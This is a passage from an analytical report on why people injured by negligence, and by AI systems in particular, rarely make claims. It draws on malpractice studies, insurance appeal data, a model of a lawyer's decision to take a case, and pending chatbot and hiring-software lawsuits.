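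*Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) compared physicians' reviews of patient files with the state's records of malpractice claims. The physicians had found 280 patients injured by negligence, of whom only 8 (2.9%) had made a claim. Some files represented more patients across the state than others. After adjusting for this, Localio and colleagues estimated that 1.5% of negligent injuries led to a claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

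The interval is so wide because there were only eight claimants. But the estimate doesn't depend much on how strictly the physicians judged the files. If one physician's opinion had been enough to call an injury negligent, the rate would have been 1.51%. Allowing for mistakes in the first screening gives rates between 1.2% and 2.2%.

Localio and colleagues estimated that about 5,400 New York patients that year had a moderate to severe disability and strong evidence of negligence but made no claim. All the state's hospital patients together made about 3,570 claims, including weak ones.

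New York had many lawyers and a lot of malpractice litigation in the 1980s, so the results might not have held elsewhere. Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the study with 14,700 files from 1992, a less litigious period, in two less litigious states. They counted any demand for compensation as a claim, even if the patient never sued. Of 161 patients with negligent injuries, 4 had claimed, and the estimated rate was 2.5%. Even when the injury caused significant or major disability, the rate was 3.8%.

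Studdert and colleagues got their claims data from insurers that covered about 80% of the malpractice market in Utah and 90% in Colorado, so they may have missed a few claims. Correcting for this would still leave the claim rate well below 10%.

### Many claims match no negligent injury

Both studies also found that most of the claims patients did make were not about injuries that the reviewers considered negligent.

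| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a negligent injury | 280 | 161 |
| Of these, patients who claimed | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated claim rate after a negligent injury | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| All claims matched to the sampled hospital stays | 47 | 18 |
| Claims with no negligent injury | 39 | 14 |

In 10 of the 14 unmatched claims from Utah and Colorado, the reviewers found no injury from treatment at all.

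Because of this mismatch, dividing the number of claims by the number of negligent injuries overstates the claim rate. New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. The claims equaled 13% of the injuries, but the true claim rate was about a ninth of that, because most claims were about something else. In a 1995 debate in the Congressional Record, a senator quoted a magazine article that made the same error. It concluded that the legal system paid one claim for every 15 torts in hospitals, which assumes that each paid claim was about one of those torts. Dividing the number of AI lawsuits by an estimate of AI injuries would repeat the mistake.

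Some of the unmatched claims may have had merit. Localio and colleagues point out that a single expert's opinion can support a lawsuit, while their protocol normally required a majority of reviewers to find negligence. In 7 of the 39 unmatched New York claims, one of the two reviewers had found negligence. Another 5 patients alleged that a doctor had failed to diagnose them at an outpatient visit before the hospital stay, a failure that a review of hospital files could easily miss.

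Reviewers also make mistakes. When a second team reread 318 of the New York files, it found about as many negligent injuries as the first team, but not the same ones. Random errors like these can leave the estimated claim rate roughly right while making the match between claims and negligence look worse than it is.

Mello and Hemenway (2004), in *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, compare malpractice claims to a screening test for a rare disease. Even a fairly good test gives mostly false positives when healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones. They calculate that patients with negligent injuries are more than 20 times as likely to claim as other patients. In the Utah and Colorado sample, 4 of 161 patients with negligent injuries claimed (2.5%), compared with 14 of about 14,500 others (0.1%). The others still made most of the claims because there were about 90 times as many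 of them.

Claims are therefore some evidence of negligence, but their number changes little when the amount of negligence changes. If hospitals in that sample had halved their negligent injuries and nothing else had changed, the number of claims would have fallen only from 18 to about 16.

### Older and poorer patients claim less

Studdert and colleagues also compared 109 Colorado patients who were injured by negligence but made no claim with 256 people who did claim. The non-claimants were 60 years old on average, against 41 for the claimants. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly serves people over 65, covered 58% of the non-claimants and 16% of the claimants. The non-claimants also had lower household incomes and less serious injuries.

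After adjusting for those differences, people aged 75 or over had about seven times the odds of being in the group without a claim as people aged 18 to 44. The confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 29.6, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Studdert and colleagues suspect that lawyers' choices explain part of the age difference. American malpractice lawyers usually earn a contingency fee, a share of the money won, and retired clients have no lost wages to add to an award.

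Miller and Sarat found that income and age did little to predict who claims, but they interviewed people who already had a grievance and compared different types of problem. The hospital studies cover one type of problem and include people who may never have had a grievance. Older patients may also find it harder to tell an injury from the illness that brought them to hospital.

Studdert and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. They knew that everyone in the group without a claim had been injured by negligence, but they did not know how many of the claimants had.

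### Surveys of injured people

Surveys cover many more kinds of injury than hospital files do. *Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States*, by the American research organisation RAND, reported that one in six Americans has an accident causing measurable economic loss. The companion brief by Hensler, Marquis and colleagues (1991), *Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States*, found that only 19% of injured people considered a liability claim. *But aren’t people running to court all the time*, a page by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends the right to sue, cites RAND figures of 10% who claimed and 2% who sued.

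These percentages are based on all accidents, including the many for which nobody else was at fault, so they do not measure underclaiming. The survey also left out some of the harms that are hardest to claim for. *RAND Survey of Compensation for Accidental Injuries in the United States* (Hensler, 2012) lists fatal injuries, injuries from pharmaceutical products and work-related stress among the exclusions.

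A RAND team later ran a similar survey that included illnesses. It screened more than 17,000 adults and questioned about 3,000 who had had a significant injury or illness in 2017. About 26% blamed someone else, 7% sought compensation and 2% sued. The law professor Ellen Bublick, who reviewed the results for Jotwell in 2025, doubts that this is too few lawsuits, since 2% of tens of millions of serious harms is still a large number.

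Of the survey respondents who blamed someone for an injury or illness they called extremely serious, 93% sought compensation. In Utah and Colorado, only 3.8% of seriously disabled patients claimed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since respondents rated their own injuries and many had not been harmed by medical treatment. But the gap is so large that much of it is probably explained by most of the patients never noticing an injury or never blaming anyone for it.

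If that is right, most people seriously injured by AI systems will claim if they learn what happened. Most of the missing claims would come from people who never connect their injury to the software. Nobody has yet done a record review of AI harms that could confirm this.

Work injuries are a useful comparison because the law is settled and workers do not have to prove fault. Yet *How Does Health Insurance Affect Workers' Compensation Filing?* (Lakdawalla, Reville and Seabury) reports that as many as half of injured workers do not file for workers' compensation. In the newer RAND survey, only 29% of people with a work injury or illness filed. The most common reason people gave for not filing was that no one was at fault, which does not matter under a no-fault system. Some of them may have had illnesses that the system does not cover. Others probably misunderstood their rights, and a court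 ruling that further settled the law would not have corrected them.

### The reasons people give for doing nothing

People who recognise a problem usually do something about it. Kritzer cites an English survey in which only one in twenty people took no action, but the survey excluded problems that people had ignored as unimportant, which lowers its rate of inaction. In an American survey from the 1970s, at least 80% of people acted on most types of problem, but fewer than half acted on job discrimination.

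Kritzer also collects the reasons people have given interviewers for not acting. Some thought acting would make no difference, or didn't want the hassle or the cost. Others feared the consequences, wanted to protect a relationship, had already left the job or the flat, or did not know whom to complain to. The surveys have too little detail to show how the reasons vary by type of problem. They also predate most of today's AI systems, so applying them to AI harms involves some guesswork.

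A person might not challenge an automated decision because she assumes it is final, particularly if the letter gives no reason that she could dispute. She may be wrong, since insurers reverse many refusals on appeal.

Many AI harms cost each victim so little that a claim may not be worth the hassle. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. Moffatt spent months writing to the airline, then brought a claim without a lawyer at an online tribunal in British Columbia. In 2024 he won about C$812, including interest and fees. He had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and access to an inexpensive tribunal. Many customers who lose a few hundred dollars to a chatbot's mistake have neither, and for most of them giving up would be reasonable.

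**Cost.** Low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them, according to *The Justice Gap* (2022), a survey by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid. Nearly half of those who had not sought help for a problem gave cost as a reason. AI cases are likely to cost more than most, because the claimant may need an expert to examine the system.

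Fear may keep some injured people from claiming. A worker who gets an unfair schedule from software may worry about losing his job, and a benefit claimant may worry about losing other payments. Someone whose face appears in a sexual deepfake may fear that a lawsuit will draw more attention to the images. A rejected job applicant has less to fear, unless she thinks other employers will hear of her complaint.

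Users who are harmed by a companion app or chatbot can easily delete it or switch to another without complaining to anyone. People cannot switch to a different tax authority or benefits agency, which may be one reason harms like Robodebt eventually produced organised complaints, although the size of the debts surely mattered too.

Some injured people do not claim because they do not know whom to ask, which is probably a bigger obstacle for AI harms than for most others. In most places, neither an employer nor its software vendor has to offer a rejected job applicant an appeal. Even where an appeal route exists, many people do not know about it. In a 2023 survey by the health policy organisation KFF, 40% of insured Americans believed they had a right to appeal a coverage refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

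Other reasons for not claiming should matter less for AI harms. Health insurance or sick pay covers part of the cost of many accidents, and people in the RAND survey often said they did not need compensation because they had other help. Job applicants have no insurance against a bad screening model. If that were the only difference between AI harms and accidents, people would claim more often over AI harms.

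### Appeals against refusals of health cover

Health insurance is one of the few areas with official data on both refusals and how people respond to them. An American patient whose insurer refuses to pay can first ask it to reconsider (an *internal appeal*). If the insurer refuses again, the patient can often go to an independent reviewer (an *external appeal*).

KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers insurance that people buy for themselves through the federal website HealthCare.gov. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* covers prior authorization in Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Prior authorization means the insurer must approve treatment before the patient receives it.

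| 2024 | HealthCare.gov plans | Medicare Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer refused | Payment after treatment | Approval before treatment |
| Refusals | About 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded, at least in part | 34% | 81% |
| Successful appeals per 10,000 refusals | About 11 | About 930 |

The two appeal rates differ so much partly because a HealthCare.gov refusal often matters less to the patient. Insurers gave administrative reasons, such as a duplicate or incomplete bill, for 25% of these refusals, and a lack of medical necessity for only 5%. Some patients will have owed nothing, or their doctor will have sent a corrected bill that the insurer paid. A Medicare Advantage patient who is refused approval for a treatment may have to go without it, and her doctor has a reason to help with the appeal.

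The Medicare Advantage figures provide stronger evidence of underclaiming. Insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals on appeal, and about 3.6 million refusals went unappealed. If more than about one in ten of the unappealed refusals would also have been reversed, then most reversible refusals were never appealed. Patients and doctors presumably appeal their best cases, so the success rate among the rest would be lower than 81%, but it would have to be far lower to fall below 10%. A reversal doesn't always mean that the original refusal was a mistake, because a doctor may have sent new documents with the appeal.

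These figures do not show how many refusals involved AI, because the HealthCare.gov data classify refusals by reason and have no category for whether software recommended them. In the 2023 lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict model, which concerns refusals recommended by software, the *Class Action Complaint* (2023) and the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) allege that roughly 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

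The alleged 0.2% appeal rate is far below the 11.5% in the official data for Medicare Advantage, the type of insurance at issue. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021* found a similarly low rate for HealthCare.gov plans, where people appealed less than 0.2% of refusals. The official rate covers every kind of prior authorization, so the rate for nursing-home care under nH Predict could be different, but 0.2% is not an established rate for Medicare patients. Even at the official rate, almost nine in ten refusals go unappealed.

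The suit's other figure, a 90% error rate, has a similar problem. According to Healthcare Dive, it is the share of appealed nH Predict refusals that UnitedHealth overturned. If both of the plaintiffs' figures are right, patients appeal 20 of every 10,000 refusals and win 18, and nobody reviews the other 9,980. The 90% figure is evidence that some refusals were wrong, but the error rate for all refusals could be much lower.

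Patients who sue can eventually get evidence that an appeal would not give them, but it takes a long time. Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* reports that a judge let part of the case go ahead in February 2025, and that in March 2026, more than two years after the suit began, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement. The case was still going in September 2026, when UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) listed eight sets of plaintiffs, five of them representing the estates of dead patients.

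In their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the plaintiffs also say that the refusals caused them to overpay for their insurance. If a court accepts this theory, the ruling might help patients who never appealed, since they all paid for the same cover. UnitedHealth is trying to add a defence against the theory.

### Chatbots as a substitute for a lawyer

People now use chatbots to draft complaints, appeals and court papers, which should make claiming easier. A chatbot can explain a refusal letter, name the agency that handles appeals and write a first draft in a few minutes. This reduces hassle and cost, helps people who don't know whom to ask, and may help some notice that they have a claim. Specialised tools such as Fight Health Insurance write appeals against insurers' refusals.

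Some people have also won in court with help from AI. NBC News reported in October 2025 that Lynn White, a tenant in Long Beach, California, had overturned an eviction on appeal after using ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity to prepare her case. Successes like hers are more likely to make the news than failures, so they are weak evidence of the average result.

The insurance data show no surge in appeals by the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Medicare Advantage patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019, 11.7% in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, according to KFF. On HealthCare.gov plans, the rate rose from under 0.2% in 2021 to 0.3% in 2024, but the states and insurers in the data changed over that period. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, so figures for 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test of whether they lead more patients to appeal.

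Court statistics are a weaker guide because they often record whether a party had a lawyer, but not whether a chatbot wrote the papers. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, such as citations to nonexistent cases. By the end of 2025 it held several hundred decisions, many of them involving people without lawyers. Chatbot-drafted filings are therefore reaching courts in some number, but the database cannot be used to measure how many extra people are claiming, because it includes only filings in which someone caught an error, and some of those people would have sued anyway.

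More claims would not necessarily mean that more people with negligent injuries were claiming. In the Utah and Colorado hospitals, one extra claim for every 1,000 patients without a negligent injury would have added about 15 claims. For patients with negligent injuries to add as many, their claim rate would have had to rise from 2.5% to about 12%. Chatbots make claiming easier for both groups, but people who never noticed an injury have no reason to ask a chatbot about it.

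## Uncertain law and the lawyer's decision to take a case

Someone with a serious injury usually needs a lawyer to take a complaint through the courts, even if a chatbot can draft it. In the United States, most lawyers who sue over injuries work for a contingency fee and pay the costs of the case as it proceeds. They lose that money if a court decides that the law gives their client no claim, so a lawyer who thinks this likely may turn the client away. This is probably the most direct way unsettled law could keep good cases out of court.

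### The lawyer's calculation

A lawyer who cares only about money takes a case if the expected fee exceeds the cost:

f × q × p × D > C

Here f is the lawyer's share of the money won, q is the chance that the courts recognise the cause of action, and p is the chance of proving the facts if they do. D is the damages, and C is what the case costs the lawyer, including time.

Suppose a lawyer would receive one third of any recovery, damages are $900,000, and the client has a 40% chance of winning if the court accepts the legal theory. If the court were certain to accept it, the expected fee would be $120,000. With costs of $60,000, the lawyer takes the case only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. New kinds of case tend to cost more, because the lawyer has to brief questions that nobody has briefed before and find experts who have never testified on them. If novelty raises the costs to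 $90,000, the chance of acceptance must be above 75%. Novelty therefore makes the court less likely to accept the theory and also raises the chance of acceptance that the lawyer needs.

The q that a lawyer needs also depends heavily on the damages:

| Damages | q needed if C is $60,000 | q needed if C is $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $450,000 | 1.00 | No q is high enough |
| $900,000 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $1,800,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
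| $3,000,000 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

With these numbers, a lawyer would refuse a client with damages of $400,000 even if the law were perfectly clear, and would take a $3 million case on a legal theory that will probably fail. Doubt about the law should matter most for cases in between. Many of the chatbot injury suits so far concern deaths, which fits this pattern but is weak evidence for it, because lawyers also prefer large cases where the law is settled.

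The formula also often overstates the lawyer's loss if the legal theory fails, because it counts the whole cost of the case. Defendants usually begin with a *motion to dismiss*, which asks the judge to end the case because the law would give no remedy even if the plaintiff's allegations were all true. Suppose the lawyer spends $20,000 up to that ruling and another $70,000 only if it is favourable. The condition becomes q × ($120,000 − $70,000) > $20,000, so a q of just over 0.4 is enough. Early rulings therefore make doubtful cases much cheaper to pursue, though an appeals court can still reverse a favourable ruling after the lawyer has spent the full $90,000.

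### What lawyers turn away

Plaintiffs' lawyers reject many cases even when the cause of action is long established. Kritzer surveyed contingency-fee lawyers in Wisconsin in the 1990s and found that they generally turned down at least as many cases as they accepted, most often because they saw no basis for holding anyone liable. William Howard's 1995 survey found that lawyers who represent workers accepted only about 5% of the people who came to them with discrimination claims.

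*Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports a survey of lawyers who handle medical negligence cases. Most said they rejected more than 90% of the cases they screened, and low damages and high costs were major reasons. More than half would not take a case they were almost certain to win unless they expected damages of at least $250,000. For a less certain case, most wanted at least $500,000.

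Those two answers fit the formula closely. If "almost certain" means a 95% chance of winning and "less certain" means about even odds, the expected value of a one-third fee is about $79,000 in the first case and $83,000 in the second. Lawyers seem to compare the expected fee with a cost of roughly $80,000. The survey offered round numbers to choose from, so the close match may be partly luck.

Courts have recognised claims for medical negligence and car accidents for generations, so q was close to 1 in most of the cases these lawyers refused. They refused because of p, D and C. This limits how much uncertain law can explain. If lawyers reject most malpractice clients under settled law, they would probably also reject most people with AI injuries even after the courts had answered every open legal question, particularly where the evidence is technical and the loss is small.

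### Who pays to settle the law

The first lawyer to bring a new kind of claim pays to find out whether the courts will accept it, and every later plaintiff can use the answer for free. Economists call this kind of information a public good, and people tend to pay for too little of it.

Let K be the cost of getting the legal question decided and c the ordinary cost of each case after that. A firm with n similar clients should go ahead if

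q × n × (f × p × D − c) > K.

Suppose the expected fee is still $120,000 and c is still $60,000, while q is 0.4 and K is $150,000. Each client is then worth 0.4 × ($120,000 − $60,000) = $24,000 to the firm before it pays K. The firm would expect to lose $126,000 with one client but gain $18,000 with seven. If seven lawyers have one client each, each does better by waiting for another to go first, even though the seven cases together are worth bringing.

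Several arrangements reduce this problem. California's courts can put similar lawsuits before a single judge, so the lawyers share the work on common questions. National Law Review reported that a San Francisco court did this in February 2026 with twelve cases against OpenAI, grouped as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that litigates against technology companies, has brought many of these suits with other firms, so it can spread K over many clients. It may also accept cases that lose money, because it wants the rulings.

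State governments can also bring the first lawsuits. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that Florida's suit against OpenAI probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow, whether or not it succeeds. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that when eight more states sued in October, their complaints shared large identical passages.

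However, one plaintiff's case helps the next plaintiff less than the formula implies. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and an appeals court's ruling binds only the courts below it. Bernard and Hendrix note that nine state courts will consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel. Liz Och, the Denver litigator, told Law Week Colorado that outcomes may differ between jurisdictions, depending partly on how comfortable judges are with the technology. A plaintiff in a tenth state might then be able to cite rulings from all nine courts without knowing how the local judge will rule.

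### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under *strict liability*, the maker of a defective product has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful. A plaintiff who can't use this rule generally has to prove negligence, which is harder and more expensive. So lawyers care a great deal about whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service.

The best-known ruling is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead in her *Order* (2025). Florida's courts had no definition of "product" that covered an app, and American courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products.

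Garcia had complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app is a product for claims arising from design defects like these, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it, such as what its characters wrote. She relied partly on a Florida case in which the plaintiff, who had been hit by a driver, blamed the ride-hailing app Lyft for distracting the driver. The court in that case treated the Lyft app as a product.

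The ruling also kept Google in the case, because Garcia alleged that the company had helped build the underlying model and supplied specialised computing. Keeping a rich defendant affects D, because a contingency-fee lawyer cares about how much money the client can actually collect.

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treated the decision as a real change. The law professor Eric Goldman thinks it is wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on his blog, he argues that intangible things are never products and that design cannot be separated from expression in practice, because nobody can explain what is defective about the app without discussing what it does. He also predicted that the ruling would lead lawyers to bring more cases, and warned that early wins like this one may give them false hope.

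Even if courts uphold the distinction between a chatbot's design and what it writes, that distinction makes the facts harder to prove. A family suing over a death would have to show that an age check or a reporting button would have prevented it, when the most disturbing evidence is often what the chatbot wrote.

In California, where most of the private suits against OpenAI are, a state judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence. If the judge in the ChatGPT cases took the same view, those plaintiffs would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence. The q in the lawyer's calculation is the chance that at least one legal theory survives, which is higher than the chance that any particular one does. This helps explain why complaints in this area list so many claims.

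OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product. Its California filings call it a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (October 2026) reports that the company made a similar argument in three Florida suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In April 2026, a federal judge let another suit, over a man who killed his mother, continue alongside a similar one in state court. Courthouse News reported the ruling, which was only about whether the two cases overlapped too much.

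### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what other people post. This defence looks weaker for chatbots than for social media because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own model. A company could still argue that the model only reworks text that other people wrote.

Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots. The most detailed rulings, however, concern social media. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court, who oversees the California social media cases, has allowed claims about the design of the platforms. Mekelburg, in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, reports that under Kuhl's approach Section 230 does not apply as long as the plaintiffs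 do not try to hold a company liable for allowing harmful content to exist. When Meta raised the defence again before the first trial, Kuhl wrote in a *Minute Order* (2026) that the company was essentially re-litigating a question she had already decided. According to National Law Review, Section 230 had yet to be argued in the coordinated ChatGPT cases as of May 2026.

Companies also rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including restriction through lawsuits. In *Garcia*, the defendants argued that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She said the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also cited a 2024 opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney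 Barrett, who asked whether a company makes any expressive choice when it leaves decisions to an AI tool. Goldman calls Conway's position clearly wrong, arguing that speech is words strung together.

Judge Conway's answer was provisional. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, points out that a defendant in federal court can't automatically appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss a case. National Law Review reports that in July 2025 the court refused permission for an early appeal. Character.AI later settled, so a lawyer considering a similar case has one trial judge's view, which no appeals court has confirmed or rejected.

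The same defence is now before another Florida federal court. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the Florida State University shooting argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. Defamation suits raise a related question. False statements that damage someone's reputation have long been grounds for a lawsuit, but it is unclear who is liable when software writes them. In July 2026, Google lost its attempt to end such a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

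### When the user did the harm

In many chatbot cases, the final act that led to the harm was the user's own. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else responsible for a suicide or a deliberate crime, unless the defendant should have foreseen it and had a duty to prevent it. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how plaintiffs are applying old doctrines such as negligence and wrongful death to harm that allegedly resulted from conversations with chatbots.

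Conway accepted this at the first stage in *Garcia*, finding that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control it. OpenAI argues the opposite about the Florida State University shooting, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The two positions can be reconciled, because a company may well foresee that lonely teenagers will become attached to a companion chatbot and still have no reason to expect a shooting by a particular adult who asks it factual questions.

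Tiffany Brown, a lawyer at Tech Justice Law, made a similar distinction on the podcast Margin of Thought. She said that a company that builds a chatbot to imitate human emotion can foresee trouble if a twelve-year-old uses it, whereas a publisher could hardly foresee that a particular book would cause a mental health crisis. She expects it will be two or three more years before it is clearer whether these theories succeed in court.

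Foreseeability also changes with time. Och gives the example of a jury in 2030 deciding what a company should have foreseen in 2026. As incidents accumulate, it gets harder for companies to say they had no warning, so the same claim may be stronger for someone injured next year than for someone injured last year. This gives lawyers another reason to wait, although deadlines for suing limit how long they can.

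The user's role affects p as well as q. A jury has to decide whether the chatbot changed what the user did, and many users were already unwell. Chatbot plaintiffs have an advantage over rejected job applicants here, because the conversations often survive in the user's account, where the family can read them.

AI agents raise the question in a different form, since the software itself may do the damage. In August 2026 Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing" under the main federal hacking law. Masnick adds that the hard part is deciding which person. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves on the grounds that the AI acted autonomously.

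### Software that screens job applicants

American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, employment agencies and their agents, and a software vendor isn't obviously any of these. *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether applicants can sue a vendor. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software, and had been rejected every time. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

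Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains how the court distinguishes software that takes part in hiring decisions from software that only carries out the employer's. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet has no part in the decision. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools reject candidates and recommend others, which is work that hiring staff used to do. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that on those allegations Workday could be the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. The claim covers only people whom Workday's own AI features screened, and leaves out anyone who failed criteria that the employer had chosen.

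In June 2026, Lin went further and held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

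These rulings raise questions for anyone who wants to sue a vendor. The plaintiffs have had much less success in getting evidence. Strydom reports that the court refused in May 2026 to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July found that Workday does not possess that data, even though it is stored on Workday's servers. The court also let Workday withhold its bias testing of one tool, because Workday's lawyers had organised the tests to give legal advice.

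Suppose the rulings on liability raise q, the chance that the law supports the claim, from 0.5 to 0.9, while the rulings on evidence cut p, the chance of proving it, from 0.4 to 0.2. The chance of winning, q × p, then falls from 20% to 18%, so the next lawyer has slightly less reason to take such a case. Small disparities show up only across thousands of applicants, so p depends largely on access to data about them.

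Whether applicants can sue as a group matters even more. If a rejected applicant might have earned $50,000 from the job, a lawyer can expect a fee of less than $7,000 at the earlier values of f and p, which would not pay for one expert. The court will hear arguments on a full class action on 9 March 2027.

Lawyers have brought few suits over hiring software so far. Claims Journal reports that experts attribute this partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI, and partly to the complexity of suing over new technology. Only the second reason bears on a lawyer's decision to take a case, and it includes the difficulty of proof and the cost of litigation as well as uncertainty about the law.

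Plaintiffs can also get around the problem by suing under a different law. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, in which the plaintiffs argue that a company that scores applicants produces consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The company would then owe applicants notices and a chance to correct errors. Plaintiffs using this theory don't have to prove discrimination, so p should be much higher, but q is uncertain because Congress wrote the law in 1970 with credit bureaus in mind.

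### Federal enforcement and state law

Most claims about biased software depend on *disparate impact*, the rule that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages a group without good reason, even if nobody intended the harm. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles discrimination charges, told its staff to close its existing ones. Mills reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute.

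Neither step repeals disparate-impact liability, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. But they have lost the EEOC's help with costs. The agency can demand an employer's records during an investigation, and it filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. Without its help, a private lawyer has to pay to get the same records, so C rises. The memo may also lower q if judges find its argument persuasive.

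Some states are passing statutes that settle the legal question. California's Companion Chatbot Law, in force since January 2026, lets an injured person sue an operator that breaks its safety rules. The plaintiff can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The fee provision matters most for small cases, because the lawyer's pay no longer depends on getting a third of the damages. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes one suit under this law, by a 13-year-old who allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month with Google's Gemini on a school laptop. The complaint also includes older claims such as negligence, presumably because Google may deny that Gemini is a companion chatbot.

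A federal law could override state statutes like this one, which is called *preemption*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override the ones the administration considered cumbersome. Congress was still debating bills in the autumn of 2026.

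A lawyer who takes a case under a state AI statute has to allow for the chance that federal law will preempt the statute before the case ends. If q would otherwise be 0.9 and the lawyer estimates a 30% chance of preemption, q falls to 0.63. Ordinary negligence claims should be safer because they rest on general law that Congress has less reason to change, though it could limit those claims too.

### The European Union's new rules

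The EU has tried to deal with p more than q. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission's examples included a job applicant discriminated against by recruitment software.

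In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. People with fault-based claims still depend on the separate rules of 27 countries. A French applicant and a Polish one may need different evidence to win the same case against the same vendor.

The revised Product Liability Directive counts software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud, so European claimants against commercial AI developers won't have to argue over whether software is a product, the question that divided the lawyers in *Garcia*. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. For chatbots that were online before the directive's start date of 9 December 2026, coverage may depend largely on whether a later update changes the chatbot enough to count as a new product.

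A claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
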